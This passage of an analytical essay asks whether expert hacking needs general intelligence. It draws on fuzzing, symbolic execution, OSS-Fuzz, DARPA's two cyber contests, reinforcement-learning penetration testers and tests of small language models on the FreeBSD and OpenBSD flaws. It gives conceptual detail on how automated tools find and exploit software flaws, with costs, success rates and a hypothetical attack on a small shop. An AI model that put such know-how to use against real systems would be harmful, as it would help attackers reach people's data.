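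Schneier's conditions fit systems that learn by trial and error better than they fit language models, which pick up many informal rules from the text they train on. Schneier (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that AI systems have become dramatically better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically in a few months. That could be because models now make better use of crashes and other feedback, because they understand more about what software is for, or both. Only an improvement in understanding would support the argument for general intelligence.

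### Shared subproblems

The premise about efficiency depends on learning many things being an efficient way to become good at one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, offers a reason to think it is, which is that tasks that look different often share deeper subproblems. A ship's captain and a smith, for example, both control their movements while correcting errors, and both organise small actions into larger ones, though an ancient Greek would have thought their work had nothing in common. If the two jobs shared no such subproblems, it would be odd for humans to be better than chimpanzees at both.

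Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI system meant to drive blue cars but not red ones. Following a road and avoiding other traffic takes the same work whatever the car's colour, so a system that could drive any blue car could also drive red ones, unless its designers took special care to prevent it. He thinks people tend to underestimate how often tasks are related like this, because they can see the objects involved, such as ships and anvils, but not the mental work.

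Some security work seems nearly the same as ordinary programming. A programmer who wants to repair the supplier page has to work out which entries it mishandles and why, and so does an attacker who wants to exploit it. Hacking seems to have less in common with writing a novel, though an attacker who writes a convincing email to the bookkeeper needs some of a novelist's sense of character.

Yudkowsky also warns against finding deep subproblems everywhere. A program doesn't need human-level intelligence to play tic-tac-toe, because there are at most $9! = 362{,}880$ orders in which to fill the nine squares and a computer can check them all. Go is far too large for that, but AlphaGo plays it better than any human and can do nothing else, although some people had predicted that Go would take general AI. The disagreement about hacking is partly about whether it resembles the two colours of car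 or these games.

The overlap between hacking and ordinary programming is also better evidence that hacking skill comes as a by-product of learning other skills than that it requires general intelligence. If the two have a lot in common, training a system to program should make it better at hacking. But developers might still find a shortcut to hacking that is useless for anything else, as the builders of chess computers did for chess.

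Humans' advantage over chimpanzees may have another explanation. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, a participant asks whether people owe their success to general intelligence or to being good at storing and passing on information. Hackers learn a lot from each other's tools and published accounts. If most of their skill comes from such stored knowledge, a narrow system with a good library of attacks could acquire much of that skill without being a good learner.

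### Past predictions

Some of the mistaken predictions about chess were specific. In 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace" of a machine far more intelligent than themselves. Three years later, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

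*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* adds the quiz show Jeopardy! and driving to the list of tasks, like chess, that machines have managed without general intelligence, so a similar prediction about hacking deserves some suspicion.

Skill at language, unlike skill at chess, has come with a broad range of other abilities. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that understanding language as well as an adult does was probably AI-complete, and that anyone who built a system that could do it would have general AI or be very close to it. The language models that now handle ordinary language well can also do many other things, including writing code, summarising court rulings and doing mathematics. This may be because developers trained them on text about everything.

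Hacking involves searching for an input that crashes a program, which is like searching for a winning move in a game. It also involves guessing what a programmer, a technician or a bookkeeper had in mind, which is more like understanding language.

The standard for what counts as real hacking may also shift. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, complained that as soon as something works, "no one calls it AI anymore". People could likewise dismiss every successful narrow tool by saying its task was never real hacking. They could then always maintain that real hacking needs general intelligence, but they could no longer use that claim to predict what a small program can do to Fennel & Rowe.

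### Are specialists cheaper?

A system that is good at one thing may be cheaper to build than one that is good at everything. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* explores this with a toy model. Each system has a social, a spatial and a scientific ability, scored from 0 to 100, and its power is the product of the three scores. The post asks readers to imagine that these systems take equal effort to build:

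| Scores | Power |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |

The most specialised system is 2.5 times as powerful as the balanced one, so building the specialist yields the most power for the effort.

The post's result depends mostly on its assumption about effort. Multiplication favours balance, because a fixed total gives the largest product when the scores are equal. The specialist's scores add up to 110. If effort depended only on the total, the same effort would produce a score of about 36.7 in every ability and a power of roughly 49,300, almost 20 times the specialist's. The post gets the opposite result by assuming that a very high score in one ability can take little effort, perhaps because adding a second strength disrupts the first, or because systems can improve themselves more easily in a narrow area.

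The model also assumes that specialists combine badly. In the post's example, joining a (100, 5, 5) system to a (5, 100, 5) system gives only (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205, which is less than either had alone. If both kept their strengths, the result would be (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000. The difference matters a lot to an attacker who has one program that finds flaws and another that writes exploits. Another commenter points out that a narrow system gains some general intelligence when a human uses it, which suggests that a person who passes results from one program to the other may improve the combination.

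Because the scores multiply, the specialist still needs some of every ability. If its two weaker scores fell from 5 to 3, its power would be 900, less than that of the balanced system, and a zero in any ability would leave it with no power. The post concludes that the most dangerous AI system might have a bare minimum of general intelligence and an overwhelming advantage in one narrow area. In hacking, such a system might be superb at analysing software and just sensible enough to choose a target and notice when a plan has failed. But multiplying the scores assumes that every ability is necessary. An attacker who only wants to crash the supplier page needs no social ability, so a zero there would not weaken the attack.

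### The limits of analysing programs

Rice's theorem, a result in mathematics, might seem to support the view that expert hacking needs general intelligence. It applies to questions about what programs do rather than how their code is written, such as "Can this program ever reveal a password?" If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no program can answer the question correctly in every case. If no mechanical method can always answer such questions, perhaps hackers need a kind of insight that narrow tools lack.

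The theorem's proof shows why this is a mistake. Suppose we had a perfect checker for programs that reveal passwords. Take any program $P$ and write a larger program that runs $P$ in isolation, where it cannot reveal anything, and reveals a password if and only if $P$ finishes. The checker could then tell us whether any given program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

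A generally intelligent AI system is also a program, so it cannot be the perfect checker either, and no one has shown that human experts can do better. Whatever examines the shop software will sometimes be wrong or give no answer. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, which real computers do not have, but even real computers have far too many possible states for anyone to check them all.

Attackers need only one flaw in one program, not a perfect checker, and they can run the program to see whether a suspected flaw is real. If some entry makes the supplier page reveal a password, a tool that tries every possible entry will eventually find it. Marta would have a harder task proving that no such entry exists. Cho cites undecidability and the vast number of possible strings as reasons why security is so difficult.

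The attacker's main problem is the number of possible input strings. There are $2^{80}$, or about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$, strings of ten bytes, and a tool that tried a billion per second would take about 38 million years to test them all. Any useful system therefore has to guess which few to try. General intelligence is necessary in practice only if it makes those guesses so much better that no feasible set of specialised rules and searches can match them.

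## Programs built only to find and exploit software flaws

Security researchers already have specialised search methods that are good at choosing which inputs to try, mainly coverage-guided fuzzing and symbolic execution. Neither uses any knowledge of shops, suppliers or bookkeepers. If programs built on them can find and exploit flaws as well as human experts can, those steps of an attack do not require general intelligence.

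### Two ways to search for a flaw

Fuzzing dates from the early 1990s, according to *Fuzzing* (2018), by Manès, Han and colleagues. The crudest fuzzers generate inputs blindly. A coverage-guided fuzzer also watches which parts of the program each input reaches, and works like this:

1. It starts with a few sample inputs, called seeds.
2. It picks one and changes it slightly, perhaps by altering a byte or deleting a few.
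3. It runs the program on the result and records the route through the code.
4. If the route includes a step between two blocks of code that no earlier input caused, it keeps the new input as another seed. Otherwise it throws the input away.
5. It goes back to step 2, and reports any input that makes the program fail.

Suppose a program prints "Hello" if it receives one particular 4-byte value, and otherwise does nothing. Each byte can have 256 values, so there are $256^4 = 4{,}294{,}967{,}296$ possible inputs. Trying all of them at a thousand per second would take almost 50 days.

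Now suppose the program checks the bytes one at a time and stops at the first wrong one. When the fuzzer gets the first byte right, the program goes on to the second check. The fuzzer keeps that input because it reached new code, and then only has to work on the remaining bytes. A fuzzer that went through the values in order would need at most 256 tries per byte, or $4 \times 256 = 1{,}024$ tries, which takes about a second. Real fuzzers make many of their changes at random, so they would take somewhat longer.

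This shortcut depends on how the programmer wrote the check. If the program compares all four bytes at once, every wrong guess takes the same path through the code and gives the fuzzer no information. Some fuzzers get around this by also recording the values the program compares.

Symbolic execution can find inputs without guessing. ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software* describes it as tracking how a program uses its input and solving mathematically for new inputs. In the example, a symbolic executor treats the four bytes as unknowns, follows the code, and determines that "Hello" appears only if each byte equals a particular value. It passes these conditions to an equation solver, which returns the bytes that satisfy them.

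The method also works when every wrong input takes the same route through the program. Suppose the program reads the four bytes as a number $x$ and prints "Hello" only if $3x + 5 = 3{,}000{,}002$. A fuzzer that tracks only the route has to guess blindly, while the solver finds $x = 999{,}999$ immediately.

Symbolic execution is difficult because a program can have so many paths. Each branch that depends on the input can double the number, so 30 such branches in a row can produce more than a billion paths ($2^{30}$), each with its own set of conditions. In *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*, Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues describe managing these paths without exhausting memory as one of the two major technical problems they had to solve.

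Neither method uses information about what a program is for. Both need a sign of failure that a machine can detect, usually a crash, so they would miss a flaw that lets an online shop's customers see each other's orders. They also start with no information about file formats. If a program accepts only valid spreadsheets, it immediately rejects most randomly altered ones, and the fuzzer never reaches the code behind that check.

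People supply some of the knowledge a fuzzer lacks. They choose good seeds, specify which failures to look for, and write a harness, a short program that feeds the fuzzer's inputs to the right part of the software. Whoever writes the harness has to understand how that software works.

### OSS-Fuzz

Google launched the OSS-Fuzz service in December 2016 to fuzz open-source software. Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page lists three fuzzing programs, libFuzzer, AFL++ and Honggfuzz, which a system called ClusterFuzz runs across many machines. The fuzzers work with sanitizers, tools that stop a program when it makes an error such as misusing memory, even if the error would not have crashed it. The service supports code written in C, C++, Rust, Go, Python, Java and JavaScript.

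Five months after its launch, OSS-Fuzz was running 10 trillion test inputs a day and had found more than 1,000 bugs, including 264 potential security vulnerabilities (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017, *OSS-Fuzz*). The latest count on Google's page, from May 2025, is over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects.

Even so, serious flaws survive years of fuzzing. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes how one of the company's researchers found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a program for playing media files, after OSS-Fuzz had been testing it for seven years. GStreamer had only two working harnesses, which reached about 19% of its code, while OpenSSL, a heavily studied encryption library, had 139. In another case, a document viewer on many Linux computers came with a library for an old file format, and nobody had added that library to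 the tests. Somebody has to notice such gaps and extend the tests to cover them.

A fuzzer can also miss flaws in code that it does reach. In an example from GitHub's researcher, a function in a small web server fails only when one field has one exact value. The fuzzer ran the function 1,910 times without hitting that value. Another flaw, in a widely used library, appears only with an input of more than 2 gigabytes, but AFL, an older fuzzer, limits inputs to 1 megabyte by default. Fuzzers also typically give each test a few thousandths of a second, so they miss failures that take longer. In an extreme case, a demonstration of one flaw took 12 hours to run.

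Language models have begun to write some of the harnesses that people used to write. According to The Hacker News (2024), a harness written by one of Google's models led to a flaw in OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades. Google said the existing harnesses written by people could not have found it. The fuzzer does the searching whoever writes the harness, but a person or model with wider knowledge has to direct it to the code it searches.

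### The Cyber Grand Challenge

OSS-Fuzz relies on people to set up the tests and deal with the results. From 2014 to 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for systems that would do everything themselves, with a first prize of $2 million. More than 100 teams registered, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016.

The systems received programs that nobody had analysed before and had to find the flaws, write exploits to use against their rivals' copies, and repair their own. Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, explains that the organisers deducted points for repairs that broke or slowed a program, and showed each system's repairs to its rivals, which could look for ways around them. The organisers physically isolated the computers so that nobody could help them. According to MIT Lincoln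 Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge* archive, the final ran for 96 rounds over just more than nine hours.

The winner was Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, a company Brumley had co-founded to develop his university group's research. Mayhem combined fuzzing with symbolic execution. Brumley reports that fuzzing produced 67% of its bugs and symbolic execution 33%, but the two often worked together. The symbolic executor would find an input that met the conditions for reaching a promising piece of code, then pass that input to the fuzzer, which found the flaw there. Mayhem also had rules for managing the contest, such as leaving a flaw in place when repairing it would slow the program too much.

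*The Only Winning Move* (fuzyll, 2016) found from the contest data that Mayhem, the winner, did nothing for about the last 30 rounds, nearly a third of the contest, because it was taking too long to receive data. To win anyway, it must have been either far ahead of its rivals or getting points for something other than hacking. The second explanation is plausible, since a team that changes nothing at least does not break its own software.

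The next day Mayhem entered the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, a hacking conference, against fourteen of the world's best human teams. Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, had told DARPA (2016) that any result but last place "would be shocking". Mayhem came last with 72,047 points, compared with 73,368 for the team above it and 113,555 for the winners, according to the organisers, Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016). But it had been ahead of some human teams at many points during the contest.

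Brumley also advised the winning human team. His students once suspected that a line of code was vulnerable but could not work out how to exploit it. Mayhem wrote the exploit in a fraction of a second, because it could keep track of a program state too complicated for a person to follow. The students were better at deciding where to look, and they could invent new kinds of attack, while Mayhem searched only for the kinds of flaw its programmers had specified.

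### How much the simplified setting helped

All the programs in the Cyber Grand Challenge ran on DECREE, an operating system built for the contest. DECREE had only seven system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to do things such as read data or send a message. The *cb-multios* project, which has adapted the contest programs for ordinary computers, notes that DECREE also had no threads, signals, shared memory or standard C library. Threads let a program do several things at once, and the result can depend on which finishes first, so a program without them is much easier to analyse. Intel's *Simics Software Automates Cyber Grand Challenge Validation* says that DARPA simplified the system to make the challenge feasible, but that the programs were much more sophisticated than toys.

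The contest's uniform setting also removed work that people have to do in OSS-Fuzz. Every program took its input in the same few ways, so one general method of connecting to them would work for all of them. Fennel & Rowe's shop software, file server and email all take input differently.

DEF CON simplified its 2016 contest so that Mayhem could take part. Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016) replaced the usual variety of challenges with only DECREE programs. Walker had called the contest the human teams' home turf, but that year it used the format Mayhem was built for. Mayhem's score is therefore good evidence that a narrow system can compete with experts at analysing one kind of program, but it is no evidence that Mayhem could have taken part in a normal year.

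But Mayhem had also worked outside DECREE. Brumley reports that his group ran it on 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, using three years of processor time spread over many rented machines. It found 13,875 new bugs. For 250 of them, it produced an exploit that opened a shell, a prompt from which an attacker can run commands. This cost 28 cents per bug and $21 per exploit.

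These were real programs, so the simplified setting cannot explain all of Mayhem's success. But Mayhem turned fewer than 2% of the bugs into exploits. Many Debian programs take input only from someone already using the computer, and an exploit for one of those would not get an outsider into Fennel & Rowe. Brumley compares the $21 with the $145,000 that a hacker known as Loki won for three exploits at a contest in 2016. The two prices are hard to compare because Loki had broken into fully updated web browsers, which companies spend heavily to protect.

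### Programs trained to attack simulated networks

Breaking into one program is only part of an attack. Some researchers have used reinforcement learning, without a language model, to train programs from scratch to move through a network. They call this automated penetration testing. A penetration test is an attack that a system's owner authorises in order to find its weaknesses.

These programs usually train in a simulator. At each step, the program chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as scanning one machine or using a certain exploit on another. The simulator returns the result and gives a reward if the program has captured something valuable. Because the exploits are only names on the list, the program learns when to use them but not how to write them.

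Large networks are difficult for programs that learn to attack through reinforcement learning. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced one of the first simulators for training them, but its learning methods were practical only for smaller networks with fewer actions. A network of 5 machines with 10 possible actions on each gives 50 choices at every step. A network of 40 machines gives 400 choices, and about a billion times as many possible sequences of ten actions ($8^{10} \approx 1.07 \times 10^9$).

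Unfamiliar networks are a bigger problem. A program that always found the customer records on the fourth machine in training may learn only to go to the fourth machine. *Mind the Gap* (2024) reports that programs trained in these simulators often generalise poorly because they overfit to particular training scenarios. *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2024) concludes that small training environments and short lists of actions make it impossible for such programs to carry out a complete penetration test.

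One remedy is to vary the training. *Mind the Gap* randomises the networks and trains the program to adapt after a little practice. The program is meant to succeed immediately only in similar networks with the same vulnerabilities. In dissimilar ones, it is meant to succeed after a few more attempts, which Marta may not allow an attacker.

*NASimJax* (2026) provides a much faster simulator, which makes training runs of a billion steps practical. The simulator can generate endless different solvable networks, and the paper tests learning methods on networks of 16, 26 and 40 machines. On Chollet's definition, a system that needs a billion steps of experience to attack 40 simulated machines has very little intelligence. That would not matter to an attacker if the skill carried over to real networks, but the evidence so far is that it does not carry over well.

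### The AI Cyber Challenge

In 2023 DARPA began a second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, in which the systems could use language models. They had to find and repair flaws in real open-source software written in C and Java. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account of its system, contrasts this with the earlier contest's "contrived computer architecture". To prove that a flaw existed, a system only had to supply an input that triggered it, not a full exploit.

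Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. The systems ran for about 143 hours, and *PatchIsland* (2026) notes that teams could not intervene after deployment. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language-model use. The organisers planted 63 flaws, mostly new ones modelled on old ones, so that a language model could not have seen them in its training data.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). Earlier figures of 77% and 61% were based on an incorrect total of 70 planted flaws. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 such flaws and 11 repairs. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), a group that included many members of the winning team, count 25 and 12 in *SoK*, a later analysis of the contest.

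DARPA gives the average cost as about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts each successful proof, repair, assessment of a bug report or linked set of these as a task. The same slides put total spending at $359,000, which comes to roughly $6,600 for each planted flaw that the teams found. This overstates the cost of finding one flaw, because several teams often found the same one and the money also paid for repairs. Many criminal groups could afford either amount.

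The teams divided the work between older methods and language models in very different ways. Trail of Bits, a security company, broke the job into fixed steps and used language models only where traditional tools fell short. Theori, another company, built its system around language models, and told Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* that it would still function without its non-AI parts. Team Atlanta, a group of universities and Samsung Research, ran many methods of both kinds side by side. The team 42-b3yond-6ug relied on fuzzing and program analysis, with language models in minor roles such as writing seeds. The figures from Zhang and colleagues show how much each team spent:

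| Team | Final score | Points for proving flaws | Spent on language models | Spent on other computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.6 | $29,400 | $73,900 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.4 | $21,100 | $18,500 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 54.3 | $11,500 | $20,300 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 52.3 | $12,200 | $63,200 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.8 | $2,900 | $54,900 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.1 | $1,100 | $38,700 |
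| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | $600 | $7,100 |

The final scores tracked spending on language models fairly closely, but the points for proving flaws did not. 42-b3yond-6ug spent less than 4% as much on language models as Team Atlanta and came second at proving flaws. It finished sixth overall mainly because it lost most of its points for repairs to a bug in its own system. Its second place makes it look somewhat better than it was, because the Trail of Bits and Theori systems largely stopped scoring partway through the final, probably after one very large program filled their disks.

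After the contest, Zhang and colleagues also ran a cleaner test, using ordinary fuzzing without a language model on the software with planted flaws. Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, for a total of 34 out of 63. The finalists found 22 of the flaws that fuzzing missed, but not the other 7.

The test that produced the 34 favoured fuzzing in one respect, because the researchers ran the fuzzer only on harnesses they knew could reach a flaw. The organisers had also deliberately made many of the C flaws easy to find, to test how well the systems repaired them. But a longer run or a different fuzzer might have found more.

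The 22 flaws that only the finalists found show more clearly what fuzzing lacks. Some could be reached only by input in a complicated file format, and others only by input that passed checks after the program had decoded or decompressed it. A language model can read the code, work out what input the program requires, and write it. In 15 of the 22 cases, the systems also had a list of recent changes to the code, which narrowed the search. Two teams used a traditional form of fuzzing directed at chosen parts of a program, but it found no flaws in the changed code that the other teams had missed. The researchers credit most of the finalists' advantage to language models, though they did not test the finalists' systems with the models removed.

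Repairs depended even more on language models, which every team used to make them. A repair has to stop the failure without breaking what the program is supposed to do. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to Claude Code, a general programming assistant from Anthropic, and checked its repairs by hand. Of the 53 repairs that had passed every automatic test, 20 were wrong. One image program no longer crashed after its repair, but it drew the wrong colours along the edges of pictures. An attacker does not need to keep the program working correctly, so a narrow system may be better suited to finding flaws than to repairing them.

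Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the finalists had gone on to find 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 other software projects, including Android and Linux. These systems are not strictly narrow, because each contains general language models. They are evidence about how far a narrow system gets and what a general model adds to it.

### Which claims these programs refute

OSS-Fuzz has found thousands of flaws that human experts had overlooked. This refutes the claim that finding flaws requires general intelligence, at least for flaws that cause a recognisable failure in software that somebody has prepared for testing. Confirming such a flaw is even easier, since the tool only has to rerun the input that caused the failure.

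Preparing software for fuzzing is an important exception. In OSS-Fuzz, a person or a language model has to understand each new piece of software well enough to write its harnesses. An attacker who wants to use the fuzzer on an unfamiliar target therefore still needs general intelligence from outside the fuzzer. Mayhem worked without this help only on programs that took their input in standard ways.

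The evidence from exploit-writing is more mixed. Mayhem cheaply wrote working exploits for real programs, so writing exploits does not always require general intelligence. But it exploited only a small share of the bugs it found, and only by methods its programmers had given it. Brumley claims only that people can teach computers "at least a little bit of what Loki does". A narrow system that could write exploits for well-defended software, such as a modern browser, would be much stronger evidence that the skill does not require general intelligence.

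Mayhem is also a counterexample to the claim that hacking skill and general ability always occur together, because it was competitive with experts at analysing DECREE programs and could do nothing else. It does not count against the by-product claim, which is about the effects of training generally able systems.

These programs provide very little evidence against the claim that the other steps of an attack require general intelligence. The programs trained in simulators plan routes through networks, but they use only exploits supplied by people, and they do poorly on networks unlike the ones they trained on. None of the systems in either DARPA contest had to choose a victim, avoid a watchful technician or deceive anyone. A fuzzer might well find the flaw in Fennel & Rowe's supplier page, but the attacker would still have to find the page, notice that the customer records were on a different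 machine, and get them out before Marta came in.

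## Which steps of an attack small language models can do

Language models can supply some of the knowledge that fuzzers lack, such as the kind of input a program expects. The largest models run in data centres, where their developers can control who uses them. But some small models have public weights and run on a single ordinary graphics card, and nobody can take them back once people have downloaded them. If one of these small models could hack expertly, restricting access to the most capable models would do little to stop criminals from using it to hack.

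In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, and gave only selected organisations access to the model. It publicised a few of the flaws, including a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, both operating systems. AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities, then tested whether much cheaper models could recognise these two flaws.

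### AISLE's test

The FreeBSD flaw is a buffer overflow. The program copies data into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that it fits. The OpenBSD flaw is subtler and involves integer overflow. The program compares two numbers wrongly if they are far enough apart, and seeing why that is dangerous takes several steps of reasoning.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, describes isolating the function (a section of a program that does one job) that contained each flaw. He showed these functions to eight small, cheap or open models, with some context about where the input came from. Each model gave a single answer without using tools. Fort later gave most of the models a repaired version of the FreeBSD function to see whether they would recognise that it was safe.

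| Model | Recognised the FreeBSD flaw | Judged the repaired code safe | Grade for the OpenBSD reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | Yes | 3 of 3 runs | A+ |
| Kimi K2 | Yes | 0 of 3 | A− |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 0 of 1 | B+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 0 of 3 | B− |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Yes | Not tested | C+ |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Yes | 0 of 3 | C |
| Codestral 2508 | Yes | 1 of 3 | D |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | 2 of 3 | F |

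All eight models recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including GPT-OSS-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion of its weights for each fragment of text and cost $0.11 per million fragments. Only GPT-OSS-120b recovered the full reasoning behind the OpenBSD flaw, and it proposed essentially the same repair that OpenBSD's developers had made. One of the eight, DeepSeek R1, is a large model with 671 billion weights, but it missed the central point about the OpenBSD flaw.

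Fort concludes that ability in security is "jagged", meaning that a model of any size can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. Qwen3 32B rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but declared the OpenBSD code sound. Fort also says that small models beat large ones at recognising that a short program was safe despite looking vulnerable, but his full results support this only weakly. GPT-OSS-20b got the answer right, but so did the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, while GPT-OSS-120b and several other small models got it wrong.

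Fort also told the models which of FreeBSD's protections would not get in the way, and asked how an attacker might exploit the flaw. They gave plausible outlines. But a working exploit also had to get around a limit on how much data the attacker could deliver at once. Mythos Preview had found an inventive way to do this, which none of the other models found, even when Fort described the problem directly. Several suggested different solutions, which he did not test. The small models described exploits but did not write any that worked. Epoch AI also finds that Mythos Preview's clearest advantage over earlier models is in developing exploits rather than finding flaws.

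Fort says his test does not show that open models can discover and exploit the flaw end to end. He considers the results an upper bound on how well the models would do if they had to search a whole codebase without hints. He still argues that the system around a model matters more than the model, a claim that would also help AISLE sell its product.

### Finding the right function

The main objection to AISLE's test is that isolating the relevant code is much of the task of finding a vulnerability. A commenter in the forum thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compares the test to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding one in a haystack. The models also had hints, such as the suggestion in Fort's instructions that they consider the kind of arithmetic that caused the OpenBSD flaw.

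Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measures how much the isolation helps. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models either the whole file containing a flaw or only the function, and ran each test eight times. None of the five was small. For the three large commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, these are the runs in which the main finding was at least partly right:

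| Flaw | Whole file | Single function |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | 2 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| OpenBSD | 0 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

So most of the difficulty with the FreeBSD flaw was choosing the function, and the models needed no further hint. The OpenBSD flaw was difficult even in isolation, and only one of the 24 runs, by Opus 4.6, explained all three parts of it. GPT-OSS-120b had explained it fully in Fort's test, but it had been given the hint about arithmetic.

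Despite these failures, large models may be able to find the OpenBSD flaw. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that another company, Vidoc Security, ran Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as agents in a coding tool. Opus reproduced the flaw in all three of its runs and GPT-5.4 in none. The same model can evidently go from no successes in eight attempts to three in three with a different setup.

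A week after his first test, Fort tried to answer the objection with a scanner that shows a cheap model every file in a codebase, one at a time. In *System Over Model*, he describes its three stages:

1. The model writes a briefing on what the file does and where outside input enters it.
2. The model searches the file for flaws, using the briefing and some worked examples of common mistakes.
3. The model reviews each finding several times and searches the rest of the code for evidence against it. Another call to a cheap model settles the doubtful cases.

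The file with the FreeBSD flaw has 1,653 lines. With the scanner, GPT-OSS-20b found the flaw in two of three runs, and GPT-5.4 found it in all three. With Semgrep's simple instruction, GPT-5.4 had made the flaw its main finding in only two of eight runs. This comparison favors the scanner slightly, because the scanner can report several findings per file and Semgrep gave full credit only for the main one. Still, nobody had to pick out the function for the scanner. Fort reports no such success with the OpenBSD flaw.

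### False alarms

A model that reports a flaw in everything would also have scored eight out of eight on the FreeBSD function, so Fort's test on the repaired version matters. Six models each examined that version three times, and in 12 of the 18 runs they still reported a vulnerability. Most of them justified this with a false technical claim.

Even a much lower rate of false alarms causes trouble when flaws are rare. Suppose a codebase has 100,000 functions, of which 10 have a serious flaw. A model examines them all, catches all 10 flaws, and raises a false alarm on only 1% of the sound functions. The share of its reports that are right is

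$$\frac{10}{10 + 0.01 \times 99{,}990} \approx \frac{10}{1{,}010} \approx 1\%$$

There are about 1,000 false alarms. An expert who spent an hour on each report would work for about 100 hours per real flaw.

At the rate in Fort's test, two in every three runs, there would be more than 66,000 false alarms. That estimate is probably too high, because a newly repaired function looks much like a flawed one, while most sound functions do not. But nobody can tell how useful a scanner is from how many known flaws it recognises.

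The usual remedy for false alarms is a second check. If it rejected 99% of them and kept 9 of the 10 real flaws, about half of the remaining reports would be right ($9/19 \approx 47\%$). This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. A model that has misread a line of code may misread it again when someone asks whether it is sure.

In Fort's scanner, such checks removed most of the false alarms but also some of the correct reports. Three of the models from his first test also ran inside the scanner. In the first test, they recognised the flawed FreeBSD function in all nine runs but judged the repaired one safe in only five of nine. Inside the scanner, they found the flaw in six of nine runs and correctly reported no such flaw in the repaired file in eight of nine. Nine runs are too few to estimate these rates well.

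The false alarms came back when the scanner was run on more code. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the blogger clearbluejar ran it with two small open models on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the publicised flaw. With Gemma 4 31B, the scanner produced 157 candidates and passed 30 as valid. Clearbluejar read all 30 and found one real defect, which was not the publicised flaw. Gemma had dismissed the publicised flaw based on a safety check that the code did not contain. That miss was bad luck, since Gemma found the flaw in all 17 repeat scans of the relevant file, but the false alarms were a more persistent problem.

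Clearbluejar then added a stage that asked the same model whether an attacker could reach each piece of suspect code. This stage cut the 30 findings to 5. In a separate test on the publicised flaw, it kept the flaw in all five trials. A filter that strong would reduce the 1,000 false alarms in the example to about 170, so roughly 6% of the reports would be right. That would be a large improvement, but an expert would still have a lot to read.

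Fort scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, which has about 35,000 files. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own checks. He and his colleagues used coding assistants to help review the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores. Some were real, previously unknown bugs, and FreeBSD's developers had confirmed a few by the time he wrote. The computing for this and his other tests cost less than $100. But Fort does not say how many of the 30 to 40 were false, and the people and coding assistants who reviewed them had much more security expertise than the small model.

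An attacker with a private copy of Fennel & Rowe's shop software could skip much of this reading by testing each suspected flaw on it. Small models might do some of this testing. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation with Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a system of open models, most of them with extra training for the job, that writes inputs to prove flaws are real. It found five unreported flaws in C and C++ programs, although three were memory leaks, in which a program fails to release memory it no longer needs. Triggering a leak can make a program run out of memory, but it won't get an attacker into the file server.

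### Beyond the two publicised flaws

Two flaws are a small sample, and AISLE has since run a much larger test. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) gave ten cheap models the files containing 95 known vulnerabilities, without describing the flaws. The models had to search files with a median total of 911 lines, rather than the whole codebase. A report counted only if it identified the right code, cause, means of attack and consequence.

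In four attempts at each flaw, the best model found 65 of the 95, and GPT-OSS-20b found 40. The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript code, 63% in PHP and 31% in C, the language of most operating systems. AISLE's AI system had originally found all 95, so the test leaves out flaws that such systems tend to miss.

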